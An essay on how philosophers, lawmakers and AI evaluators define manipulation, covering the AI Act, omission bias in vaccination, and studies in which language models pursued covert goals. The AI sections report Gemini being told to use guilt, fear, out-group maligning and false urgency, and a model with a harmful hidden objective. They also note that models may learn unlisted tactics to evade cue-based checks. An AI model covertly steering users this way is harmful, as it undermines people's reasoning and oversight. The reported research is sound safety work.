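Claudia Mills also uses the influencer's standard, but applies it to reasons and arguments. In her 1995 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, objects that this leaves out manipulation that offers no reasons, such as a homeowner baking cookies before a viewing because the smell makes buyers more inclined to make an offer.

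The political theorist Keith Dowding describes ideal persuasion in a deliberative democracy rather than defining manipulation. His conditions prohibit persuaders from appealing to reasons they do not accept or emotions they do not share. This excludes the swindler and Gorin's politician, who quotes Scripture without believing it. But it seems to exclude too much. Suppose an atheist tells a Christian, who knows she is an atheist, that according to the Gospels he should welcome strangers. She does not accept the Gospels as a reason, but she may be helping him work out what his own beliefs require.

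### Sincere people with bad ideals

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, applies the influencer's standard to people with appalling ideals. A racist school principal speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group because he thinks it is good for her to fear his own group. He may want to stop her thinking clearly, since he believes she ought to submit without thinking. He is moving her towards what he considers her ideal state, so on Noggle's account he does not manipulate her.

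Werner also imagines Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. On this account, Egon can deceive people and play on their emotions whenever it suits him without manipulating anyone. He is an extreme case, but most people's ideas of what is good for others are somewhat self-serving. The less someone has thought about other people's needs, the more easily he avoids counting as manipulative, although we would expect him to be more manipulative than most.

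The account can also count harmless influence as manipulation. If the principal is helpful and informative out of professional habit, while still thinking the student would be better off uneducated, he is leading her astray by his own standard. Noggle could reply that acting from habit is not an attempt to lead anyone astray. This seems right, but it raises the question of what a manipulator has to intend.

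Klenk presses that question in *Interpersonal Manipulation* with the example of a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils will eat more of the healthy dishes. Klenk thinks the manager manipulates them. But the manager's aim is for the pupils to eat salad, and at most he tolerates their choosing it for a poor reason. He is therefore not a manipulator if manipulation requires aiming at poor reasoning, but if foreseeing it is enough, then the principal also manipulates his student on the day he is kind to her.

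In another of Klenk's cases, a politician makes sexist comments to anger the opposition, because their anger will rally his supporters. Anger is a reasonable response to sexist comments, and the politician can agree that it is, so he need not be trying to make his opponents feel an inappropriate emotion. Klenk argues that trickery accounts could cover such cases only by adding norms for the influencer's conduct, such as a norm of honest intentions. He thinks those norms could then identify manipulation on their own, and his own account keeps only a norm of that kind, on which a manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons.

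Werner's most interesting objection is about someone who sincerely wants to avoid manipulating others. Suppose a daughter who values independence is discussing a care home with her father, who values company. She could ask what she would think ideal in his place with her own values, but that ignores who he is. Or she could ask what would be ideal given all his values, but then she is using his standard instead of her own. On Noggle's account, she should be guided by her own view of what is ideal *for him*. Werner argues that Noggle cannot specify where that view lies between these extremes without making a claim about what is really good for him.

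Other people will find the account even harder to apply. Noggle concedes that to find out whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, we would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that we should encourage people to examine their own intentions instead of relying on blame. In a later article, he suggested using objective criteria for questions of public policy, such as whether doctors should nudge their patients. Werner replies that the word "manipulation" would then have two meanings with no systematic link between them.

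### An objective standard

Jason Hanna uses an objective standard throughout. The non-rational means in his definition must in fact worsen the target's deliberation, whatever either party believes. Applying this standard does not require knowing the influencer's ideals, and the principal and Egon cannot escape the charge of manipulation by having bad ones. Hanna gives up the parallel with lying and argues that a person can manipulate someone without being to blame for it. The astrologer might therefore manipulate her client innocently, if offering a horoscope counts as a non-rational means.

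But anyone who holds this view has to prove what the correct standard is. One line of arithmetic is enough in the gambler's case, but judging Janice's guilt requires a theory of what adult children owe their parents. Noggle doubted that there is an objective standard for appropriate emotions, and Werner agrees that there may be none for some of the attitudes that manipulators influence.

Werner adds that, under an objective standard, influence can count as manipulation even when both people have reached the same view after careful thought. Suppose an abbot and a novice have both concluded, after years of study, that worldly ambition is shameful, and the abbot uses silence and chanting to deepen the novice's shame. If ambition is not shameful, the standard implies that the abbot is manipulating him. This seems odd, because the novice shares the belief and has examined it as carefully as anyone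 could.

A sensible compromise would be to use objective norms where they exist, as they do for roulette, and some other standard elsewhere. But someone must decide which questions have objective answers, and people disagree about that most in moral cases, where the definition was already hard to apply.

Ordinary usage of the word "manipulation" does not settle whose standard should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill thinks this usage is inconsistent about whether the fault has to be objective or only a fault in the manipulator's eyes. In the workshop draft of her paper, she chose the manipulator's ideals. She defined manipulation as intentionally and directly influencing someone so that they fall short of those ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or are unlikely to be in the present context. In the definition she published in 2014,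 she refers only to "ideals", without saying whose.

Barnhill added the clause about self-interest because she thought Noggle's definition too broad. In one of her invented examples, a vice-president gets an insecure president to approve torture by flattering his image of himself as a tough man. In another, a political adviser gets a president to approve it by telling him that tough decisions will win him re-election. Both presidents fall short of moral ideals, but Barnhill counts only the flattery as manipulation, because the adviser appeals to the president's interests. The clause separates the two cases, but it also requires another standard for what is in a person's interest.

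If people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently, collecting more examples will not show which standard of good reasoning it implies, so anyone defining it has to choose a standard for a particular purpose. For example, the astrologer's beliefs are relevant to deciding whether to blame her, but someone deciding whether to protect her client has reason to ask whether horoscopes work.

### The target's own present standard

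On a third view, influence is manipulative if it moves the target away from what she herself now thinks she ought to believe, want or feel. Gorin took roughly this approach when he judged Ms Jackson's refusal of treatment by her own beliefs and values. Someone who uses this standard does not have to prove that it is correct and cannot be accused of imposing his own views on the target.

Noggle rejected the target's standard because influencers often do not know what their targets consider ideal, so they could manipulate people without realising it. Kate Manne has pointed out that his own choice, the influencer's standard, has a matching drawback, since targets often do not know what influencers consider ideal. Noggle's objection therefore gives little reason to prefer either standard.

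A more serious problem is that some people's standards make them easy to exploit, and this view protects them least even though they seem to need it most. Werner mentions people who are irrationally guilt-ridden or submissive. Suppose a man believes that he ought to feel guilty whenever he disappoints anyone, and his brother gets money from him by sighing. The man feels as guilty as he thinks he should, so by his own standard nothing has gone wrong, and the same is true of the gambler.

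An influencer could also change a person's standard of good reasoning before exploiting them. A cult recruiter might spend a year teaching a convert that doubt is a sin. Once she believes this, he can use her fear of doubting to get her to hand over her savings, and by her new standard he isn't manipulating her.

The view can handle some of these cases if the target's standards conflict. The gambler probably also believes that a wheel cannot remember where the ball last landed. If so, his belief that black is due violates another of his own standards, and we could say that the host exploits the inconsistency. But we would have to know which belief he would give up if he noticed the conflict, and that depends on what he would think after reflection.

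### The target's standard under idealised conditions

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a definition based on reflection of this kind. A statement is manipulative if it leads its audience away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Roughly, these are conditions in which people have the relevant information and enough time to consider it. Tarsney offers the definition for AI-generated content, which he thinks should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people.

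The definition does not mention the influencer's intentions, which is useful when the influencer is a machine. Anyone who adopts it has to describe good *conditions* for reasoning but not good reasoning itself, because the standard is the target's own judgement under those conditions.

Conditions this modest can sometimes be created to test the verdict. Someone could give the gambler a record of 100,000 spins and a free afternoon. The record should contain about 1,300 points where the last six results were red, and he could check that black came next about 49% of the time. If he then said he should never have raised his stake, we could call the host manipulative without imposing an outside standard on the gambler.

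But suppose he studies the record and still thinks black was due. The definition then implies that the host did not manipulate him, which is hard to believe. One could answer that he needs better information or more time, but if we count the conditions as good enough only when he reaches the right answer, we are using the objective standard after all.

Someone also has to choose the conditions, and that choice can determine the verdict. Requiring "relevant information" raises Noggle's difficulty about relevance again. If Anna chose the information for Bob to reflect on, she would leave out the facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him. Bob would want to include them. Including everything that either of them thinks relevant is fairer, but it does not settle how prominent each fact should be.

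The problem is harder with the donor who responded to a photograph of one child. We could ask what she would endorse after studying the statistics in a quiet room, or after spending a week with the children. Someone who thinks good moral reasoning weighs every life equally will probably favour the quiet room, and someone who thinks it involves responding to particular people will favour the visit. Each of them has already relied on a standard of good reasoning to choose the conditions.

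Reflection on most serious questions also includes hearing arguments, and arguments can be used to manipulate. A person might be convinced of whichever conclusion she hears argued for first. We could admit only good arguments to the imagined reflection, but then we need an objective standard for arguments. We could admit all arguments, but then a sophist might determine what the target would endorse. Or we could let the target choose which arguments to hear, but then the process depends on her present standard, and the cult's convert will refuse to listen to critics. Excluding only manipulative arguments would be circular, because we introduced the idealised conditions to identify which arguments are manipulative.

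Jacques killed himself after his cousin James persuaded him that God does not exist. He reasoned in conditions that were close to ideal in some respects, since he heard the best arguments against God's existence and took time to reflect on them. If he would have made the same choice with even more information and time, James did not manipulate him under Tarsney's definition. Anyone who thinks James did manipulate him will have to say that James's motives matter, or that Jacques was wrong about what makes life worth living.

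Perhaps the best response is to call influence manipulative only when the target would reject its result under every reasonable version of the conditions. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's treatment of the coffee mug, which ranks two options only when a person's choices do not conflict. By this test, the host probably manipulates the gambler, because most people would change their minds about roulette however one explained it to them. The test doesn't settle the case of the photograph if the quiet room and the visit lead to different answers. It also requires some view about which versions of the conditions are reasonable, though a much weaker one than a complete standard of good reasoning.

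### Inducing mistakes

Noggle's 2025 book defends the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake is adopting a faulty mental state in cases of trickery, and acting against one's better judgment in cases of pressure.

For pressure, this account uses the target's own standard, because it compares what she does with what she judges best. It doesn't specify whose standard counts for trickery. Werner thought an earlier version of the account seemed neutral about whose perspective identifies a mistake, though Noggle had described that version as an extension of his 1996 view.

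In *An Elusive Concept*, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that people can manipulate others without inducing any mistake. He criticizes the theory in Noggle's earlier articles, but the claims he attacks are still part of the Mistake Account. In one of his cases, taken from Barnhill, a couple are discussing whether to go camping, and the partner who wants to go calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other partner gives in, correctly judging that going is now better than disappointing them.

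This is a strong counterexample, because giving in is sensible and the manoeuvre still seems manipulative. Barnhill sets the case aside as manipulation of a *situation*, in which the influencer changes the circumstances so that the ideal response is the one he wants. Noggle's 1996 article similarly covers only influence on the person. But a theory of pressure can hardly leave such cases out, since pressure often works by changing an option's consequences.

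Cohen's other cases are less clear. Gabby is indifferent between options A and D, and Daphne, who would benefit from D, leads her to D through B and C, giving reasonable arguments at each step. A beggar watches a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father acts on his own values when he gives. Many people will agree with Cohen that Daphne and the beggar are manipulators, but someone could call them good at choosing their moment.

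Cohen also argues that inducing a faulty state is not enough for manipulation. For example, a grumpy man who knows where the market is might tell a passer-by that he doesn't, to avoid a conversation. The passer-by now has a false belief but does not seem to have been manipulated. Noggle's 1996 article explicitly counts lies as manipulation, so Noggle would have to say that the passer-by was manipulated.

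Cohen concludes that manipulation has no strict definition. He treats it as a cluster of features, none of which is required. One feature is exploiting the target's psychological vulnerabilities, so anyone applying the concept may still need a standard for what counts as a vulnerability. However, that standard may matter less in any one case.

### Interfering with responses to reasons

On Massimo Renzo's (2025) account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons for action, in order to make her fall short. She may fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The manipulator undermines her efforts by using her rational capacities rather than bypassing them.

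The clause about wrong reasons covers influence that leads to a good choice. The surgeon's patient who agrees to a beneficial operation because he likes the sound of "survival" does what he has reason to do, but not for that reason. If the surgeon intended this, Renzo's account can explain what she did wrong even though the operation was good for him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the account is hard to evaluate without knowing which kind of reasons it refers to. If a person's reasons depend on his beliefs, the gambler has a reason to bet more on black, and the host does not interfere with his response to it. If they depend on the facts, the host does interfere with the gambler's response to his reasons.

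Moral and prudential reasons can also conflict. Suppose someone flatters an accountant into reporting her employer's fraud, even though she will lose her job. If only her own interests count, the flattery has led her to act against her reasons. If her moral reasons count and outweigh the others, she has done the right thing, though perhaps not for the right reason. To say how the flattery made her fall short, we therefore need to know how to weigh honesty against a salary.

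Noggle has suggested that the Mistake Account, too, can be stated in terms of tracking reasons. If so, it inherits the same question.

### Choices unlike the critic's own

Someone who doesn't explicitly choose a standard of good reasoning may use their own without noticing. Sarah Skwire suspected Akerlof and Shiller of doing this in *Phishing for Phools*.

Suppose a cleaner borrows £200 for her daughter's birthday party and repays £260. She may know the cost exactly and consider the party worth it. An economist who would never take such a loan may still conclude that she cannot have thought about the cost and that the lender must have exploited her short-sightedness, even though he knows from her choice alone only that she did something he would not do.

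An objective standard does not protect her from this inference if the economist mistakes his own preferences for the standard. A standard based on how she would reason under idealised conditions does not protect her either if he imagines that she would come to agree with him after long reflection. Her own present standard protects her better, but under it a lender who exploited a customer's settled belief that small monthly payments always mean a cheap loan would not count as manipulating the customer.

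The complaint does not show that the lender is innocent. The economist could look for better evidence than his own disapproval, such as what happens when the lender prints the total repayment in large type at the top of the form. If far fewer people then take the loan, some earlier borrowers probably misjudged what they would pay. Calling that a mistake assumes only that borrowers want to know the price, which very few would deny.

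## Approximate definitions in law and AI testing

Perhaps people who write laws or test AI systems can work with a rough definition of manipulation that gets the important cases right. A legislator doesn't need a theory of good reasoning to make lenders print the total repayment in large type, for example. This is a possible reply to the third step of the argument, which says that nobody can apply the bias-exploitation definition without a standard of good reasoning.

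### Sellers and predictable consumers

Hanson and Kysar (1999), in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, define manipulation as the use of cognitive biases to influence people's perceptions and, through them, their behaviour. They write about products liability, the law on who pays when a product injures someone. Other legal scholars had treated consumers' biases as fixed, so that if people misjudged a danger, regulators could correct them by rewording the warning. Hanson and Kysar replied that manufacturers can use the same psychology to get people to ignore a danger, through advertising, promotions and prices. It therefore matters little whether consumers would otherwise overestimate or underestimate risks, because sellers have a reason to push the estimate down either way.

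Manufacturers may exploit biases without knowing it. Calo (2014) summarises the economic reason in *Digital Market Manipulation*: firms that don't exploit biases may lose business to firms that do. Hanson and Kysar (1999) present evidence from supermarkets, petrol stations and especially the cigarette industry.

Hanson and Kysar's standard of good reasoning is expected utility theory, on which a rational person weights the value to her of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. A 10% chance of $1,000 is worth $100 on average and a 25% chance of $100 is worth $25, so she should ordinarily take the first. But they add in a footnote that someone who needs money to eat may prefer the second. They also quote a warning that one can almost always assign a person utilities that make her count as maximising something. This is how the perfectly rational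 Ruth came to make no mistakes. Legal economists often equate utility with money, perhaps to avoid this problem, but that makes it irrational for the person who needs to eat to prefer the second option.

This weakness in the standard matters little in products liability. The complaint against manufacturers is that they make people think products are safer than they are, and we can check beliefs about safety against injury records. Someone who thinks a ladder injures one buyer in a million, when it injures one in ten thousand, is mistaken on any view of good reasoning.

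The remedy that Hanson and Kysar (2000) discuss relies even less on a definition of manipulation. Under enterprise liability, manufacturers pay for the injuries their products cause, whether or not they were at fault. If one ladder in ten thousand causes an injury costing £10,000, the manufacturer pays an average of £1 per ladder and can add this to the price. Buyers then pay for the danger even if an advertisement has made them forget it. The definition helps to explain why the law should change, but no court has to apply it by deciding whether an advertisement exploited a bias. The method depends on counting injuries and putting a price on them, so it would not help with a voter who changed her mind for a bad reason.

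Calo calls market manipulation "nudging for profit" and argues that digital technology lets firms find, and even trigger, the weaknesses of individual consumers. He imagines an obese man who is trying not to snack and gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop exactly when he is least likely to resist. He also describes a marketing study that claimed women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to focus on such moments when selling beauty products.

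Calo thinks the literature lacks a rigorous account of when using data against consumers should concern the law. He asks, for example, how texting people at their most impulsive differs from putting impulse purchases by the till. The bias-exploitation definition doesn't separate the two, since both rely on impulsiveness. We can easily condemn the doughnut shop because Calo tells us that the man is trying not to snack. But the shop's data might show only that he buys doughnuts at four o'clock, as someone who likes doughnuts would also do.

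His proposed remedies again avoid defining what counts as a weakness. Companies would set up boards to review their research on consumers, and would have to offer paid versions of their services with more privacy. A firm that knows less about its customers has fewer opportunities to exploit any weakness they have.

### A right against manipulation

The law sometimes has to judge a particular attempt at influence. In 2016, Cass Sunstein proposed that such an attempt is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In his 2025 book, he argues for a legal right against some forms of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for this purpose if it identifies the forms that governments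 should regulate.

Applying the word "sufficiently" in the 2016 test requires two judgements. The first is how much reflection a choice needs. The shopper in the earlier example was right to pick a £20 kettle by its brand, so a seller who relied on the brand would not discourage any reflection she should have done. The same amount of thought would be far too little for a house. The second judgement is about the quality of the reflection, because a person can think for hours about a misleading selection of facts. Both judgements require at least part of a standard of good reasoning.

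This matters more in some of Sunstein's introductory cases than in others. A hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning compulsory fees of $90. A property company gets prospective tenants to focus on the monthly rent and overlook the very high costs of electricity, water and repairs. Guests and tenants want to know what they will pay, so hardly anyone would say that these sellers had sufficiently engaged their customers' reflection.

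In a third, harder case, a city makes utilities supply clean energy by default, and customers who want to save money can opt out. Many customers will probably never think about it. Someone who believes customers ought to care about pollution may say the default leads them to the choice they would make on good reflection, while someone who thinks customers are entitled to consider only the price may say the city is exploiting their inertia.

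Legislators can require the hotel to advertise $290. That rule is precise even though the definition of manipulation behind it is not, and an inspector can enforce it without asking how guests reason. But it covers only the tricks that legislators thought of. A general right against manipulation also covers new tricks, though a judge ruling on one would have to decide what "sufficiently" means.

### The EU's AI Act

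Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The prohibition also covers systems that have this effect even if it is not their objective. It applies only if the distortion leads people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same condition about significant harm.

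Neither provision mentions cognitive biases, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions describe manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit them, among other weaknesses.

The second provision is easier to apply than a definition based on biases, because a court can establish someone's age or disability without a theory of good reasoning. But the provision doesn't cover weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, such as the sensitivity to wording that led physicians to prefer surgery when they read about survival rather than death.

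The first provision covers everyone, so its wording matters more. It requires that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which does not separate manipulation from persuasion, because a good argument can also change a decision. The distinction therefore depends on the phrase "informed decision", which the Act does not define. Suppose an AI adviser tells a patient only that 90% of patients survive an operation. He is informed in the sense that he has the relevant fact and can work out the mortality rate from it. If an informed decision also requires giving that fact its proper weight, he may not have made one, and a judge would need a view about what the proper weight is.

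The wording is close to that of the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, whose usual test is a practice's effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Courts have long experience with this imaginary consumer. The standard allows them to avoid protecting people from every foolish choice, but they still have to decide how much care is reasonable.

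The significant harm condition keeps many difficult cases out of court. If the patient recovers, nobody has to decide whether the adviser exploited a flaw in the patient's reasoning. But the condition also means that the Act permits manipulation that benefits its target, which is the usual drawback of outcome accounts.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported tests of the company's language model Gemini 3 Pro, for which they had to turn a rough definition of harmful manipulation into measurements. They define it as influencing people's decisions by deliberately "circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", for example by exploiting heuristics or biases or by misrepresenting information.

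The nine studies had 10,101 participants, of whom 3,590 were in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Each participant answered a question about public policy, finance or health. In public policy, participants might say how far they supported letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they said which of two invented food supplements they preferred. They then learned more about the subject and answered again.

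About a third of the participants learned more by turning over cards that favoured one answer. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one answer. The researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative cues in one condition. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

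One measure was whether people changed sides. The table, calculated from the published counts, covers participants whose first answer opposed the side that the cards or Gemini favoured.

| Domain | Changed sides after reading cards | After talking to Gemini with only a goal | After talking to Gemini told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
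| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy and finance, Gemini changed significantly more minds than the cards did, but telling it to use manipulative cues made no significant difference. In health, it changed more minds than the cards only when told to use the cues. Among people who were neutral or already leaned Gemini's way, the researchers also counted those who moved at least half of the remaining distance towards its answer. In finance, 17% did so after reading the cards, 42% after talking to Gemini when it had only a goal, and 49% after talking to Gemini when it was told to use the cues.

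The effects on behaviour were smaller. Participants in the finance studies could stake an extra bonus of about a dollar on the investment strategy they had chosen. Of those who had read the cards, 52% did so, compared with 60% and 62% in the two Gemini conditions. In public policy, Gemini made people more likely to agree to sign a petition but not significantly more likely to donate. In health, it had no significant effect on either action the researchers measured.

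None of these measures requires a standard of good reasoning, because they count every move towards Gemini's answer, whether or not it was a mistake. A participant who moved her money because Gemini explained the value of diversification counts the same as one who moved it because Gemini frightened her. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call what they measure "persuasive" and not "manipulative" efficacy. They suggest that Gemini may have done well in finance partly because conversation helped people engage with the technical details. Results may also have differed between domains because the cards were unusually persuasive in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

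### Who chose the manipulative cues

The evaluation's second measure concerns what Gemini said to people rather than what they did afterwards. The researchers counted responses that contained at least one of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making someone doubt their surroundings or their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. In the public policy conversations, the only ones with human participants that they analysed this way, 30.3% of responses contained a cue when they had told Gemini to use them, and 8.8% did when they had given it only a goal. In simulated conversations, where a language model played the participant, the figures were 64.5% and 22.3%, and 1.9% when they had told Gemini to help the user decide.

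Gemini used cues in more than three times as many responses when told to, but the share of people who changed sides on public policy rose only from 46% to 49%. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's answer in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt when participants were already resisting. Still, the results show that counting cues is a poor way to predict how many people a model will influence.

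The choice of cues depends on a standard of good reasoning. The researchers consulted independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, then took the eight cues from the taxonomy that El-Sayed and colleagues published in 2024. The experts considered these cues the most important for detecting threats to people's ability to deliberate. The list leaves out framing effects, so a model that always quoted survival rates to get patients to accept surgery could score zero.

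The definitions of the cues also contain judgements about how people ought to feel. An appeal to fear counts only if it produces "excessive negative emotions" by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. The definition of an appeal to guilt has no such condition, and covers making someone feel they have done something wrong or caused harm. Mike's guilt trip would count even if Janice deserved to feel guilty, but so would a friend telling Mike he ought to be ashamed of how he treats his daughter.

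Another language model acted as the judge and did the counting. It agreed with expert labels on about 95% of clear examples, but with human labels on only 57% of a harder set of responses, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. In a small sample of the harder set, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with laypeople, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Everyone had written definitions to work from but still needed to use judgement.

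An imperfect list can still help developers compare models. If one version of a model frightens people with invented dangers three times as often as another, a developer has a reason to prefer the other, even if nobody can say exactly where legitimate warnings end. The comparison becomes less reliable if the developer trains the model to avoid the listed cues, because the model may learn to use methods the list leaves out.

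Akbulut and colleagues are cautious about applying their results elsewhere. The experiments used only text, involved one person at a time and did no real harm. They did not test highly personalised or subliminal techniques aimed at vulnerable people. The results in India also differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

### Instructions for models and warnings for users

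Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to the bias-exploitation definition than the AI Act does. It tells Claude not to use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Unlike DeepMind's cue, this wording allows Claude to make someone feel guilty if the guilt is deserved. But Claude then has to judge whether the guilt is deserved and whether the appeal is relevant, and Noggle conceded that nobody has a procedure for deciding which facts are relevant to a choice.

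The constitution also offers a rougher check. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign. This resembles judging the influence by the person's own standard once she knows how she is being influenced. An AI adviser that chose to quote the survival rate for its effect on the patient might not want to tell her why.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested the effect of giving people such information. They asked 488 participants to seek advice from a language model pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's tactics, such as flattery and appeals to authority, and the incentives behind them. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than the beliefs of participants without the interface.

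Disclosing an influence is a sensible precaution, but people's reactions to the disclosure do not show whether the influence worked through a flaw in their reasoning. Manipulation therefore cannot be defined as influence that disappears when disclosed. A warning about a speaker's motives may lead people to reject a sound argument, as the retired teacher might have done if she had known that the swindler earned a fee. Some influence also survives disclosure, as Mike's guilt trip does.

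Smith and colleagues avoid the question of flaws by defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective. By that definition, Gemini was apparently trying to manipulate people in both of DeepMind's conditions, because it always had a covert goal. By DeepMind's measure, fewer than one in ten of its responses contained a manipulative cue when it had only the goal. A developer who wanted a low score could therefore choose DeepMind's measure. The developer could also get a low score under Smith and colleagues' definition by telling users the goal, however much the model then frightened them.

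### Doing without a sharp definition

Some philosophers think we should not expect a sharp definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen describes it with a cluster of features that includes exploiting vulnerabilities, getting into the target's head, lacking transparency, having effects the target does not want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites these features. The more of them an attempt at influence has, and the more strongly it has them, the closer it comes to a clear case of manipulation.

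This lets us call the doughnut shop's text manipulative without first deciding whether impulsiveness is a flaw in reasoning. The text arrives at a moment chosen for reasons the man does not know, leads him to do what he is trying to avoid, and is not what people expect of a bakery. The charity that shows donors one named child is a harder case, because people expect charities to use photographs and many donors are glad to have given. Whether the charity manipulates them therefore depends largely on whether it exploits a vulnerability. To decide that, we need to know how donors ought to respond to the photograph.

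A cluster also has no clear boundary, which is a problem for a law that has to permit some conduct and punish the rest. This matters less for Cohen, who denies that manipulation is even typically bad and counts many harmless ways of smoothing over social awkwardness as manipulation. But a legislator who accepted his view would still have to work out which manipulation to prohibit.

Barnhill gave more practical advice in 2022. She thinks that, for many purposes in applied ethics, we should identify the specific feature that made someone complain of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. With the hotel, the feature is that guests learn the full price too late. We can object to this without calling it manipulation, and a regulator can prohibit it.

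The advice also helps people who disagree to at least find out what they disagree about. Two people arguing over the charity might discover that one objects to its silence about the other children, while the second thinks donors already know about them. They could settle that by asking donors. But if the first person instead objects that donors give too much weight to one child, they again need a standard of good reasoning to decide how much weight is too much.

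Sophie Gibert argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. On her view, when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right of the target's. If she is correct, we can ask what rights people have instead of how they ought to reason. For example, a swindler who gets a woman's savings by lying infringes her property rights, whether or not she was foolish to believe him.

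A suitable right is harder to find in the surgeon's case. An obvious candidate is the patient's right not to be operated on without his valid consent. But according to the encyclopedia, medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation makes consent invalid, while agreeing far less about which influences are manipulative. If the surgeon infringes this right only because she manipulated the patient into agreeing, we need to know whether she manipulated him before we can say whether she infringed it. Gibert could answer that consent depends on something else, such as whether the patient understood the risk. But the patient did understand that one in ten dies, so the surgeon would then seem to have done nothing wrong, even if he agreed only because he liked the sound of "survival".

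## Where moral theories disagree about what is a bias

A regulator who makes a hotel advertise its full price can rely on a standard that the guests share, since they want to know what they will pay. Moral questions often lack a shared standard. People who hold different moral theories disagree about which acts are right, so they may also disagree about which ways of thinking are mistakes. Psychologists use the term *omission bias* for the tendency to treat harm caused by action as worse than equal harm that someone allows. Many moral philosophers believe that causing harm really is worse than allowing it, so they may deny that this tendency is a bias.

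### Refusing a vaccine

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children, not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students said how many of these deaths the government should tolerate in a compulsory vaccination programme. Someone who wanted to minimise deaths would accept up to 9 in 10,000. Only 9% of the students gave an answer that high, while 57% gave a figure from 1 to 8 and 23% would tolerate no deaths at all.

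Many of the students apparently objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived. When Ritov and Baron asked them to suppose that the vaccine could kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, acceptance of 9 deaths rose to 47%. Raising the price of the vaccine from $2 to $10 made almost no difference. Some students objected to compulsion, but this does not seem to fully explain the low figures, because the programme was just as compulsory when acceptance rose.

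In another experiment, 24 students decided whether to vaccinate an imaginary child of their own against a flu that killed 10 in 10,000. On average, they would accept a death rate of up to 5.5 in 10,000 from side effects. When the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed to prevent the flu, they would accept a death rate of up to 7.1 in 10,000. A parent who cared only about whether her child survived would give the same answer in both cases. One participant in a pilot study wrote that she would feel more responsible if the vaccine killed her child than if the flu did.

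These studies asked small groups of students to make imaginary decisions, and Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether such studies have found either a preference for omissions or a bias. The evidence about moral judgement is better. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* records a successful replication, with 313 participants, of an early experiment in which people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combines 21 samples and finds an average effect of just under half a standard deviation, though with a wide margin of error and some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame.

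### A leaflet for parents

Suppose the disease kills 10 in 10,000 children and the vaccine kills 5. A mother who refuses the vaccine doubles her daughter's risk of dying. If only outcomes count, she has made a mistake. If causing a death is worse than allowing one, it depends how much worse. Let a death she causes count *w* times as much as a death she allows. Refusing is then the better choice if

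5*w* > 10, or *w* > 2.

| How bad a death she causes is, compared with one she allows | Most vaccine deaths per 10,000 at which she should vaccinate | Is it a mistake to refuse a vaccine that kills 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 9 | Yes |
| One and a half times as bad | 6 | Yes |
| Twice as bad | 4 | No, as the options are equally bad |
| Three times as bad | 3 | No |
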